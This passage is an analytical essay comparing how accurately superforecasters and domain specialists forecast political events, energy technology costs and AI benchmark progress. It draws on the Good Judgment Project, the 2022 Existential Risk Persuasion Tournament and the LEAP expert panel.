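Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers then led the Good Judgment Project, one of five teams in the IARPA tournament of 2011–2015. The tournament had about 500 questions, which stayed open for around 100 days on average. IARPA excluded events that seemed less than 10% or more than 90% likely when it wrote the question. Participants needed at least a bachelor's degree, and 63% had a master's or higher, but the project didn't select them for expertise in the subjects they would forecast.

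Beadle gives estimates of how much each part of the project's method improved accuracy. Less than an hour of training in probability added 6–11%. Working in teams or trading in a prediction market added 10–20% over forecasting alone. Giving more weight to the best forecasters and adjusting the pooled result added 15–35% over a plain average. People who knew more about politics were more accurate, so generalists also benefited from knowing the subject.

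These experiments compared ordinary forecasters with each other and with superforecasters. They show that some people forecast better than others and that training helps, but they don't compare either group with specialists. People who make that comparison usually cite the claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%.

### The 30% claim

In November 2013 the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius wrote that the Good Judgment Project's top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average intelligence analyst with access to intercepts and other secret data. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes a more careful version of the claim, which says that the project, not its top forecasters, beat a prediction market of analysts by "25 or 30 percent".

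That market was the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, where US analysts traded on the outcomes of events. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) describe it as one of two crowd-forecasting platforms that US intelligence agencies sponsored between 2010 and 2020 but struggled to use in their regular analysis.

People who cite a source for the 30% usually cite an unpublished 2015 paper by Seth Goldstein, who managed the tournament for IARPA, and colleagues. They compared the two projects on 139 questions from 2013 and 2014. The analysts' market had a Brier score of 0.23, and the best of the Good Judgment Project's methods scored 0.15, which is 34.7% lower before rounding. The result depended heavily on how Goldstein's team combined the forecasts:

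| How the Good Judgment Project's forecasts were combined | Result against the analysts' market |
|---|---|
| Plain average | Notably worse |
| Prediction market | About the same |
| Best weighted and adjusted pool | 34.7% better |

The best method was called "All Surveys Logit". It took recent forecasts from a selection of participants and gave more weight to those with better records, more expertise and more promising psychological test results. It then "extremised" the pooled forecast, which means moving it towards 0% or 100%. A common way to do this is

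p′ = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

where p is the pooled probability and a is a number above 1. With a = 2, a forecast of 70% becomes about 84%. Extremising is useful when people have different pieces of evidence that point the same way, because each person's caution reflects only the evidence they have. If events that the pool rates at 70% happen 85% of the time, the adjustment lowers the expected Brier score from 0.15 to about 0.13. If they happen 70% of the time, it raises the score from 0.21 to about 0.23. The right value of a therefore has to come from past results.

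Goldstein's team chose All Surveys Logit after seeing how about twenty methods had performed, so luck may have made it look better than it was. The team replied that several other methods were within 2% of it. More importantly, nobody applied such a method to the analysts' forecasts. Because the two prediction markets did about equally well, technicalities and Misha_Yagudin think that much of the gap came from the method and that a similar pool of analysts would have closed part of it, which is plausible but untested. Participants in the Good Judgment Project also received gift cards, and analysts may have given too much weight to information because it was secret.

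The comparison is weak evidence about how well specialists forecast in any case, because analysts chose which questions to answer and nobody outside the agencies knows whether they kept to their own subjects. Christian Ruhl, who has co-written a paper on government forecasting, made this point in a comment on the Arb review. For example, an expert on the Horn of Africa might have forecast the price of the rouble as a break from work or for practice.

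Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the project and sells superforecasters' predictions, accepted much of this. Two of its managers, Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, confirmed that All Surveys Logit had used forecasts from both ordinary forecasters and superforecasters, and that no data directly compare superforecasters with the analysts. They also don't know what Ignatius saw, because fewer than 20% of the 139 questions had closed when his column appeared.

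Their reply offers an indirect comparison instead. The following year, superforecasters had their own prediction market, and its accuracy didn't differ significantly from that of All Surveys Logit. All Surveys Logit had done 34.7% better than the analysts' market the year before, so if it and the superforecasters' market were equally good, superforecasters would probably have beaten the analysts too. But this comparison combines results from different years and questions, and the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the two methods were equally good. It also compares superforecasters with analysts in general, not with specialists forecasting in their own field.

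The analysts' written reports are closer to specialist work. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared these reports with the analysts' own prediction market and found the market more accurate. Reading the reports didn't make readers more accurate on average. However, the reports expressed uncertainty in words, so other analysts had to read them and estimate the probabilities they implied. A critic, David Mandel, pointed out that these readers' estimates closely followed their personal opinions. The reports' Brier score ranged from 0.145 to 0.362 depending on who read them, a larger gap than the one behind the 30% claim.

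### The one comparison of two crowds

The Arb review looked for every study that compared experts with skilled forecasters or prediction markets. It reports 99% confidence that skilled forecasters beat the public and 95% confidence that they beat simple models, but it found surprisingly little evidence that they beat experts. In some studies the experts had goals other than accuracy, and others had too few experts to make a good pool.

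Only one study compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, an unpublished extension of work by Sell and colleagues (2021), who ran a disease-forecasting tournament with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the forecasting company Hypermind. In the published study, 562 volunteers answered 61 questions about 19 diseases. The extension found that forecasters were about 3% more accurate than health professionals. This is a small difference, such as the gap between Brier scores of 0.200 and 0.206, and it is less than the Good Judgment Project gained from an hour's training. The two groups were probably about equally good.

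The health professionals had also volunteered for a forecasting tournament, so they may have been better at probability than most of their colleagues. The review assigns a 33% probability to the claim that expertise, basic training and a willingness to forecast regularly are enough to match the best forecasters. It took about two working weeks to produce and describes most of its conclusions as uncertain.

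### How much does deeper knowledge help?

Forecasting studies in social science and medicine can test this more directly, because they include people with different amounts of relevant knowledge.

In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked 208 academic experts to forecast the results of an experiment in which online workers pressed two keys alternately for ten minutes under different incentives, such as a small payment per hundred presses or a donation to charity. The experts saw the results for three incentives and predicted the other 15. As a group, they predicted the number of key presses more accurately than students and online workers did, but were no better at ranking the incentives by effectiveness. Among the experts, accuracy was not associated with academic rank, citations, field or experience with similar experiments. The average of their forecasts was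 more accurate than 96% of the individual experts.

Some expertise therefore helped, but more expertise didn't help further. One reason may be that the three example results gave everyone the scale of the answer, which experts often know and outsiders don't. A generalist who reads a good summary of AI hardware trends before forecasting gets similar help.

The Forecasting Collaborative (2023), a large group of social scientists, found slightly more benefit from specialising. Its members ran two tournaments on how American society would change over the following months, including in political polarisation, life satisfaction and racial bias. Each team received past data and made monthly forecasts. On average, the 86 teams in the first tournament and the 120 in the second were no more accurate than simple statistical rules or the pooled forecasts of 802 members of the public. Teams did better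 if they had expertise in the subject they were forecasting, included several disciplines or used simpler models. These are correlations, and teams chose their own subjects, so the specialists may also have been more motivated. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat all social scientists, or all AI researchers, as equally expert.

In April 2020 Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts, including epidemiologists and statisticians, and 2,086 members of the public how severe the COVID-19 pandemic would be by the end of the year. The experts were more accurate than the public, including the quarter who scored highest on a numeracy test, but they still greatly underestimated the pandemic's severity. Each expert gave four ranges, each meant to have a 75% chance of containing the correct answer. On average, three of the four should have contained it, but only 1.8 did.

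Numeracy alone was therefore no substitute for knowing about epidemics. The study doesn't show how superforecasters would have done, since a high numeracy score isn't a record of accurate forecasts. It shows that specialists can clearly beat outsiders and still be badly overconfident. Someone using the experts' forecasts would have done better to widen their ranges than to replace the experts with members of the public.

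FFI's *Assessing the Accuracy of Norwegian Expert Predictions on the War in Ukraine* (2024) is a rare test of specialists forecasting a break with the past. It examined 173 predictions that ten frequently quoted experts had made in the media. The outcome they considered most likely happened 81% of the time, but always predicting "no change" would have been right 80% of the time. They were right only 48% of the time on whether Russia would launch a full-scale invasion and how it would unfold, which is evidence against the idea that specialists' main advantage is noticing change early. The experts who missed the invasion were about as accurate on other questions as those who saw it coming.

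Journalists chose these ten people, and Tetlock found that more famous experts tended to be less accurate. A less famous specialist in Russian logistics may have made better forecasts. The study also included no generalists for comparison.

Self-rated expertise doesn't seem to identify the best forecasters either. A 2022 paper that Misha_Yagudin quoted in a comment on the Arb review found that it didn't help predict who would be consistently accurate. How people updated their forecasts and how their answers compared with the consensus were better predictors.

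### Forecasts of technology

Energy forecasting is closer to AI forecasting than political forecasting is, because energy specialists also forecast the cost and performance of one component. In *Comparing Expert Elicitation and Model-Based Probabilistic Technology Cost Forecasts for the Energy Transition* (2021), Meng, Way and colleagues compared experts' past cost forecasts for six energy technologies with their actual costs in 2019. They also tested how well two simple models would have predicted those costs from the data available when the experts answered.

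One model was a generalised form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. The other was Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles:

cost = starting cost × (total production ÷ starting production)⁻ᵇ

If b is 0.32, each doubling lowers the cost by about 20%, so three doublings roughly halve it. Neither model contains information about how a solar panel or battery works.

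The models' forecasts were generally closer to the actual costs than the experts' were. Costs fell faster than nearly all the forecasts from either group predicted. For 2030, experts also gave narrower ranges than the models did. The experts were working entirely within their speciality, so ignorance of other components can't explain their errors. They may have taken an inside view and focused on unsolved problems, while a trend also reflects researchers' past success in solving earlier ones.

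A specialist could still improve on such a model, for example by supplying the forecast of future production that Wright's law needs. Meng and colleagues compared experts with models, but did not test experts who were given the models' forecasts and asked to adjust them. Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007), in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*, recommend mechanically combining judgement with quantitative forecasts, which can improve accuracy even when one of the two is less accurate alone.

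In *An Examination of Factors Affecting Accuracy in Technology Forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) studied a wider range of technologies. They tested nine features of past forecasts, and only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. But a larger share of the events that experts predicted eventually happened. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best for predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods for predicting when. Whether something will ever happen is an easier question, since a forecast with no deadline can't fail. The difference still matters for AI, because people often treat a specialist's judgement that a capability is possible as a forecast of when it will arrive.

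Neither energy specialists nor the experts in Fye's sample were compared with proven generalists. The 2022 tournament on threats to humanity did compare domain experts with such generalists, known as superforecasters, and its questions covered climate technology as well as AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had performed equally well overall on the 38 questions resolved by mid-2025.

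### What carries over to AI

Forecasting skill is partly general, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to AI. In Tetlock's study, people who did well on short-range questions also tended to do well on long-range ones and on questions outside their field. In the Norwegian tournament, the 100 participants FFI chose for their accuracy on the first 25 questions stayed more accurate on the next 125. It is reasonable to expect people with good records in forecasting politics to be better than average at forecasting AI, as long as they learn the basics of the subject.

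It's less clear that generalists would beat AI specialists, because they may have done well in politics partly for a reason that doesn't apply to AI. Political experts predicted too much change, and hedgehogs did so more than foxes. Moving forecasts towards the status quo would have improved accuracy in Tetlock's study, because most governments survive the year and most borders stay where they are. In energy technology, forecasters have usually predicted too little change, and AI forecasters have recently made the same error, so moving towards the status quo would reduce accuracy on most AI benchmarks. Superforecasters who had learned that habit from geopolitical questions would need to start from the usual rate of change instead of assuming no change.

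Tetlock told WNYC Studios that hedgehogs had made a disproportionate share of the most far-sighted predictions of the previous 50 years, although their predictions were worse on average. Winston Churchill was right about Nazi Germany in 1933 and badly wrong about India, and Tetlock attributes both judgments to Churchill's fixed belief that the British Empire was under threat. A researcher who believed ten years ago that more computing power would keep producing more capable AI had one big idea and was largely right. That success doesn't show whether the same idea will lead to an accurate forecast of when machines will outperform people at every task.

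The IARPA tournament results apply best to AI questions that resolve within a year. Beadle reports that Tetlock's experts did little better than random guessing when forecasting about five years ahead, and most forecasts of whole-system milestones extend at least that far. AI has steadier trends than politics, so forecasters may be able to predict it further ahead, but we can't tell from the tournament how much further. The tournament also excluded events that seemed very unlikely, which are the events people disagree about most when judging catastrophic risk.

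Subject knowledge may matter more for forecasting AI than for forecasting politics. An attentive newspaper reader can follow an election almost as well as a political scientist can, but probably can't judge whether a new training method will work on larger models. Researchers at AI companies also see results months before the public does. The Arb reviewers gave a 40% probability that expertise significantly improves forecasts in complex fields such as machine learning. They suggested recruiting machine-learning researchers who enjoy forecasting, then selecting those with good records. This would test subject knowledge and forecasting skill together, which none of the political studies did.

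Specialists can also contribute without making the final forecast. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock says that political experts are very good at asking insightful questions and imagining possible futures. For example, a chip engineer could identify the three developments that would end a hardware trend, and generalists could estimate how likely each one is. But the study of Quebec suggests using such scenarios cautiously, because detailed scenarios made good forecasters worse.

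## The 2022 tournament that set AI experts against superforecasters

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters answered the same questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. The two groups tied overall on the 38 of 172 questions scored so far, but AI experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to the rapid AI progress that followed. This may be because they knew more about AI, or because experts expect fast progress in their own field, which happened to be right for AI.

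### Stages and incentives

The tournament brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. (*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) swaps the two numbers, but a companion post by Hadshar counts answers from 88 superforecasters on the risk of an AI catastrophe.) Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the four stages in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first forecast alone. They then joined teams of only superforecasters or only experts, with experts from all fields together, and revised their forecasts. In the third stage the organisers merged these into mixed teams, and in the fourth each team saw other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants explained their reasoning at every stage and wrote about five million words.

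Everyone had to forecast the risks of catastrophe and extinction. Each person also received a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions and could answer more. Many questions covered several dates, which is presumably how the institute arrived at a total of 172.

The organisers rewarded accuracy on questions that would resolve soon, and gave prizes for good explanations. They could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate long-range forecasts. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had described this "slow accuracy feedback" as a reason why ordinary tournaments don't suit the subject. For dates after 2030, the institute therefore used "reciprocal scoring", in which participants predicted the answers of other experts and superforecasters and earned more the closer they came.

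Reciprocal scoring assumes that people who can predict other careful forecasters can also predict events. Superforecasters predicted other forecasters better than experts did, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, who form a small community and often discuss forecasts with each other. The two groups were equally good at predicting the experts. The institute has scored 38 questions so far by comparing the forecasts with what happened, so those scores don't have this problem.

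The tournament was supposed to show whether people with different knowledge could persuade each other. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's views. Karger admitted that the design was flawed for the shorter-range questions. The tournament covered so many subjects that too few people forecast the same question both early and late, so nobody can tell whether superforecasters learned anything about AI benchmarks from the experts on their teams.

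Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, thought the number of questions was part of the problem. In an account quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, he wrote that the organisers asked participants to concentrate on at least 15 of the 59 questions and encouraged them to cover more. He would have preferred to spend the time on a few central disagreements, such as when AI would become dangerous.

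### Who the AI experts were

Independent analysts sorted the 80 experts by their publications and work history. They counted 32 experts on AI, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear weapons and 9 on climate change. The remaining 15 were "general" experts, who study long-term risks to humanity. The sample included both graduate students and well-published AI researchers.

None of the tournament's categories separates component specialists from other experts. An engineer who designs training chips and a policy analyst who writes about AI accidents could both count as AI experts. McCluskey didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, and felt he knew as much about AI risk as the experts he met. He saw only a small fraction of the participants, so he may have missed the machine-learning researchers. Still, the "expert" and "generalist" on some teams may have had similar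 knowledge of AI.

The organisers recruited partly from groups that work on threats to humanity. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that movement has long paid attention to risks from AI. Experts also dropped out much more often (51% against 19%). An AI researcher who expected little from the technology had less reason to join or stay in a long tournament about extinction.

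Few AI experts answered any one of the shorter-range questions. Hadshar gives the numbers for two questions about advanced AI:

| Question | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Will the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirm that AGI exists? | 5 | 27–32 |
| When will a system meet a list of criteria for "advanced AI"? | 9 | 32–34 |

With five people, the median is the third-highest answer, so one person can change it a lot. If similar numbers of experts answered the benchmark questions, the expert results on them come from fewer than ten people.

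### What they expected from AI

The accuracy study covers three benchmarks and one competition. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, MMLU of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long passages of text. The competition was the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probability each group had given to what happened:

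| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters | Experts' probability ÷ superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 2.5 |

AI progress surprised both groups. Treating each row as a yes-or-no event gives the experts a Brier score of 0.58 and the superforecasters 0.82, both far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. The comparison is harsh because all four events happened, so anyone who gave high probabilities to everything would look good. Still, it shows how poorly the experts foresaw the next three years.

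McCluskey's account suggests one reason why superforecasters expected less. Many of them suspected that recent progress was the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment before. They took an outside view based on AI researchers' decades of promising too much. An outside view based on recent benchmark scores would have given a higher forecast. One superforecaster thought it was a great mystery how an AI could understand causes and effects. McCluskey pointed this person to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed mathematical methods for reasoning about causes, and the obstacle then seemed less serious. In that case, another superforecaster supplied the knowledge of one component of AI that removed a false obstacle.

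Teams also disagreed about scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's performance and the computing power and data used to train it. Some argued that these laws would continue to hold, while others argued that progress would need new breakthroughs. Karger said people who worried less about AI were more confident that scaling would slow down.

The two groups' forecasts were close on some questions. The tournament's 2023 report, as quoted by Astral Codex Ten, describes little or no separation between their forecasts of 2030 scores on the same three benchmarks. Superforecasters may have expected AI to reach similar scores, but later. Karger also described "remarkable agreement" about capabilities in general. For example, the experts expected AI to have written three New York Times bestsellers by 2038 and the superforecasters by 2050, which he considered fairly close.

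### A lead on AI and a tie overall

The most and least accurate groups differed overall by 0.18 standard deviations, which wasn't statistically significant. That is roughly the distance from the 50th to the 57th percentile. Such a small gap seems hard to reconcile with a table in which experts gave the outcomes that occurred two to four times the probability that superforecasters did.

Part of the explanation is that the study compared superforecasters with experts answering questions in their own field. It therefore combined AI experts' answers about AI with nuclear experts' answers about nuclear weapons and climate experts' answers about carbon capture. The four AI outcomes made up about a tenth of the questions. Suppose experts had led by 0.5 standard deviations on those four. They would only have needed to trail by 0.06 on the other 34 to finish level. (These two numbers are invented.)

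Many of the other questions also concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, and such questions hardly separate sensible forecasters. If one person gives such an event a 1% chance and another gives it 3%, their squared gaps are 0.0001 and 0.0009. On olympiad gold, the squared gaps were 0.95 for superforecasters and 0.84 for AI experts, a difference more than a hundred times as large.

The tie shows that being an expert in any of these fields was a poor guide to a person's accuracy, but not that AI experts and superforecasters forecast AI equally well. A real difference may also have been too small to detect with 38 questions and a few dozen experts.

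### Green hydrogen and carbon capture

The experts lost their lead to the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50, so the experts' error was a third larger. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 0.32 million tonnes and experts 0.60 million, 32 and 60 times the actual amount.

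In all six cases, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. They were more accurate on the four AI outcomes, where progress was fast, and less accurate on the two climate outcomes, where it was slow. Someone with no knowledge of AI or hydrogen could have produced the same pattern by always predicting more progress than the superforecasters did.

The comparison is limited because different people made the two sets of forecasts and the tournament had only nine climate experts. A climate change expert may not know much about the electrolysers that make hydrogen or the price of the electricity they use, so these experts may have been forecasting outside their speciality without the study recording it.

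Meng, Way and colleagues found that the energy experts they studied had mostly underestimated how fast costs would fall. The study included no superforecasters, so the specialists could still have been more optimistic than generalists would have been. But the finding means that users of expert forecasts can't correct them simply by always expecting slower progress than the experts do.

### Knowledge or optimism?

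If AI experts did better because they knew more, they should also have been better at telling which kinds of AI progress would be fast and which slow. Optimism alone would raise all their forecasts by a similar amount. If we model each group's forecasts as a bell curve, with both curves equally wide, the experts' curve is higher than the superforecasters' by about 0.5 standard deviations for MATH, 0.8 for MMLU, 0.7 for QuALITY and 0.6 for the olympiad.

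These shifts are fairly similar, as the optimism explanation predicts. But a researcher who understood in 2022 that larger models were improving at many tasks at once could also have raised all four forecasts by similar amounts. The outcomes don't show whether optimism or knowledge raised the forecasts, because AI did better than expected on all four.

Other forecasts from the tournament suggest a third explanation. Hadshar reports median dates for "advanced AI", meaning a single system that can pass a two-hour Turing test with questioners trying to catch it out, answer expert questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems, and learn an old Atari game from 100 hours of play or less. The median was 2046 for AI experts, 2060 for superforecasters, and 2046 for experts of all kinds. More than half of all the experts came from outside AI, so people who studied pathogens or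 nuclear weapons seem to have expected advanced AI about as soon as the AI experts did.

The same pattern appeared in forecasts of whether Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050. AI experts gave it 46%, all experts 45.5% and superforecasters 20.5%. On these questions it made little difference whether an expert specialised in AI. The gap between experts and superforecasters may have come from the experts' community, where many people already took rapid AI progress seriously, or from the superforecasters' unusual scepticism. AI experts stood out only for 2030, with 9% against 3% for all experts and 1% for superforecasters, but the 9% comes from just five people.

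Some evidence suggests that knowledge also helped. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the long term but not about the short term. If enthusiasm or alarm fully explained their forecasts, the short-term ones should have been extreme too. Jacob Steinhardt's benchmark contest provides similar evidence. In the first year, both sides underestimated progress on the MATH benchmark. Sarma and colleagues report that machine-learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year, while superforecasters continued to underestimate progress. A fixed habit of optimism wouldn't produce that improvement. But the informed side was mainly Steinhardt himself, and raising one's forecasts after a surprise doesn't take deep knowledge of the subject.

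Several kinds of data would separate the explanations better:

- **AI questions on which progress was slow.** If AI experts know more, they should give lower forecasts than superforecasters on some of these. If they are only optimistic, their forecasts should still be higher.
- **Forecasts by experts outside their own field.** Suppose AI experts were as hopeful about hydrogen as the climate experts were. That would suggest a general optimism about technology, or a shared outlook among the people who joined. If each group was hopeful only about its own subject, enthusiasm for one's own work would be the better explanation.
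- **Forecasts corrected for average optimism.** Researchers could measure how far each group's forecasts ran high or low on one set of questions, adjust for it, and score the group on a second set. Any lead that survived the adjustment would have to come from knowing which developments were likelier than others.

The tournament produced some of the second kind of data, because experts received questions at random from every field. These data are hard to use mainly because each question has few answers.

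### Simple rules, pooled forecasts and the public

Individual forecasters did not beat the no-change and trend rules, but this is little evidence of how well they forecast AI, because the rules had an advantage on slow-moving quantities and rare events. A no-change rule would have done very well on whether a country would use a nuclear weapon, but on MATH it would have repeated the 2022 score and missed the improvement.

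Taking the median forecast raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was much more than choosing the right kind of participant did. The institute found weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, but none that they beat trend extrapolation, so the trend is a good place to start for someone who needs a quick forecast. However, some of the most important AI outcomes had no trend to extrapolate. For example, AI had never won an olympiad gold, so forecasters had to decide which other measurements were relevant.

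Educated members of the public, whom the institute also asked similar questions, scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the third percentile. That gap is ten times the one between the tournament's best and worst groups. People with a good forecasting record or relevant expertise clearly did better than people with neither, but it hardly mattered which of the two they had.

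Some of the gap probably came from effort. Tournament participants had four months to think, teammates to argue with and money to win, whereas the institute found its public sample online. The comparison can't show how an outsider would do after working on the same questions for that long.

### How much four outcomes can show

The four AI outcomes weren't independent. Better language models raised scores on all three benchmarks, and progress in mathematical reasoning helped with both MATH and the olympiad. If the outcomes had been independent, someone who initially trusted the two groups equally on AI could multiply the ratios in the table and get odds of about 65 to 1 that the experts' forecasts were better. If a single development caused all four, they count as one observation and the odds are only between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. The right odds are somewhere in between, probably closer to the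 lower figures.

The timing also matters, because participants made their last forecasts by 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Superforecasters who thought of AI as a field with a long record of hype could hold that view more easily before the release. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, median forecasts from a later survey were close to the actual scores on most of the benchmarks it covered. The large errors of 2022 may therefore have come from a single surprise that forecasters have since adjusted to, in which case the experts' lead may also have shrunk.

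The small number of experts is a more serious limit. For example, the tournament asked whether, by 2100, the world economy would ever exceed its previous record by more than 15% in one year. Five AI experts answered, with a median of 25%. The institute later asked a larger group the same question in a survey, and the median of 23 AI experts was 5%. The superforecasters' median barely changed, from 2.75% with 34 people to 3% with 78. The experts' median was therefore about nine times the superforecasters' in the tournament, but less than twice theirs in the survey. The survey offered no reward for accuracy, which could explain part of the change.

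All 38 outcomes were known within three years, and most whole-system milestones are much further away. The same survey suggests that superforecasters had trouble giving consistent answers about those milestones. They gave a 3.8% chance of such an economic boom by 2070 when the question called it "transformative AI", but only a 3% chance by 2100 when it didn't, even though a later deadline can't make the boom less likely. They also gave a 13% chance that AI would be a cheap substitute for human labour by 2070, after expecting "advanced AI" by 2060. Those last two answers could both be right because the definitions differ, but we couldn't tell which to believe from a good record on benchmark scores. Accuracy on the resolved questions was also unrelated to people's views on long-term risk. AI experts put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 3%, and superforecasters put it at 0.38%.

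### The questions that resolve in 2030

The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. Those on AI include the date of the first publicly known advanced system and whether Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists. The Bostrom question is about a whole-system milestone, and the groups disagree widely on it, with AI experts giving a yes about a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. But the outcome depends on one man's judgement, and it may not show which group forecasts better. If he hasn't affirmed AGI, the squared errors will be 0.008 for AI experts and 0.0001 for superforecasters, a difference too small to mean much. If he has, both groups will have been badly wrong, with squared errors of 0.83 for the experts and 0.98 for the superforecasters.

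Other questions cover US spending on computer research, the share of people in the mostly rich OECD countries who are working or looking for work, and the share of US GDP from software and information services. These could provide the missing test of how well AI experts forecast slow change, because employment may move little even while benchmark scores rise quickly. If AI experts expected large economic effects by 2030 and superforecasters didn't, the results should show whether the experts' advantage in forecasting what AI can do extends to forecasting what happens when people use it.

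Forecasts about green hydrogen and carbon capture will be tested again, along with forecasts about the share of electricity from solar and wind power and the rise in global temperature. If the climate experts' forecasts prove too high a second time, that would strengthen the case that they were optimistic about their field in general and hadn't just misjudged 2024. The remaining questions concern nuclear weapons and public health emergencies. Both groups expected about two health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by 2030, so the outcome won't favour either.

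## Expert panels and forecasting surveys scored since 2025

On some questions, the 2022 tournament compared superforecasters with as few as five AI experts. In June 2025 the same institute began a larger comparison, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks experts, superforecasters and the public for new AI forecasts about once a month. Experts from different fields have given much the same forecasts. Superforecasters at first expected slightly slower progress than experts did, but by spring 2026 they expected some milestones sooner. On some capability questions, progress has already exceeded both groups' forecasts.

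### The panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* covers 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three survey waves: 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Ten of the computer scientists are among the 200 most-cited authors in AI, and 20 of the industry members work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

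Experts earn about $167 a survey and superforecasters $83, and both can win prizes for accuracy and good explanations. Superforecasters nevertheless spend a median of 90 minutes on each survey, compared with 44 for experts.

People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of the experts the institute invited but 28% of those who answered. For staff of the leading AI laboratories, the shares were 18% and 8%. The institute weights the answers to correct for both imbalances, which hardly changes the results. But if the laboratory staff who didn't answer knew something that their colleagues on the panel didn't, weighting can't recover it.

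### Little difference between fields

LEAP's four categories of expert are the nearest thing to a test by speciality, though each covers much more than one component. A chip designer at Nvidia and a researcher who trains language models would both count as industry. Still, computer scientists and industry staff generally know more about how AI systems work than economists and policy specialists do. If that knowledge strongly affected forecasts, the forecasts should differ between categories.

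The four categories of forecasters rarely differed significantly in how much AI progress they predicted. The institute compared all six pairs of categories on 68 forecasts in which one direction clearly meant more AI progress, for a total of 408 comparisons. Of these, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 20. The excess is weak evidence of real differences, because the 68 forecasts came from only 14 questions and one unusual set of answers could affect several comparisons.

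However, the test could easily have missed small differences. With about 60 people in each category, it would reliably detect a gap only if a random member of one category predicted faster progress than a random member of the other at least about 65% of the time. The overall gap between experts and superforecasters was smaller, with the expert predicting faster progress in about 55% of random pairs. The test would usually miss a gap of that size between computer scientists and economists.

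Individual experts disagreed a great deal, and their disagreement accounted for about half of the variation in forecasts. Each person's own uncertainty accounted for the rest. An expert's field is therefore a poor guide to what they will forecast. If forecasts remain similar across categories, the categories will also be about equally accurate, and anyone looking for the best forecasters will have to rely on individual records.

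In the first three waves, superforecasters expected significantly less progress than experts in 26% of forecasts and significantly more in 4%, and the two groups did not clearly differ in the rest. One of the widest gaps was over driverless cars. The median expert expected them to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, while the median superforecaster expected 8%.

Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also helped write the LEAP paper, explained his forecast for driverless cars in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Driverless cars provided 0.27% of trips in late 2024, and Mayland assumed that this share would double every year, reaching 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030. The median expert expected 7.3% in 2027. Mayland suspected that experts had paid too little attention to regulation and to the work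 of expanding from city to city. The 2027 result will help test whether experts can tell which kinds of AI progress will be slow or are optimistic about all of them.

### A scenario question that readers misunderstood

LEAP asked experts what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario for AI progress as the best match for reality. The experts' forecasts were 23% for the "rapid" scenario, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer, and 28% for the "slow" one. This became LEAP's most widely repeated result, but it was repeated as the chance that each scenario would happen.

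Bouchard (2025) pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* that the share of people expected to choose a scenario isn't the same as the scenario's probability. Suppose a panellist thinks there is a 51% chance of rapid progress, and that everyone will recognise it if it happens. The average share they expect to choose "rapid" is 51%, but the most likely share is 100%. The question didn't make clear which number to give, so nobody can work out the panellists' probabilities from their answers.

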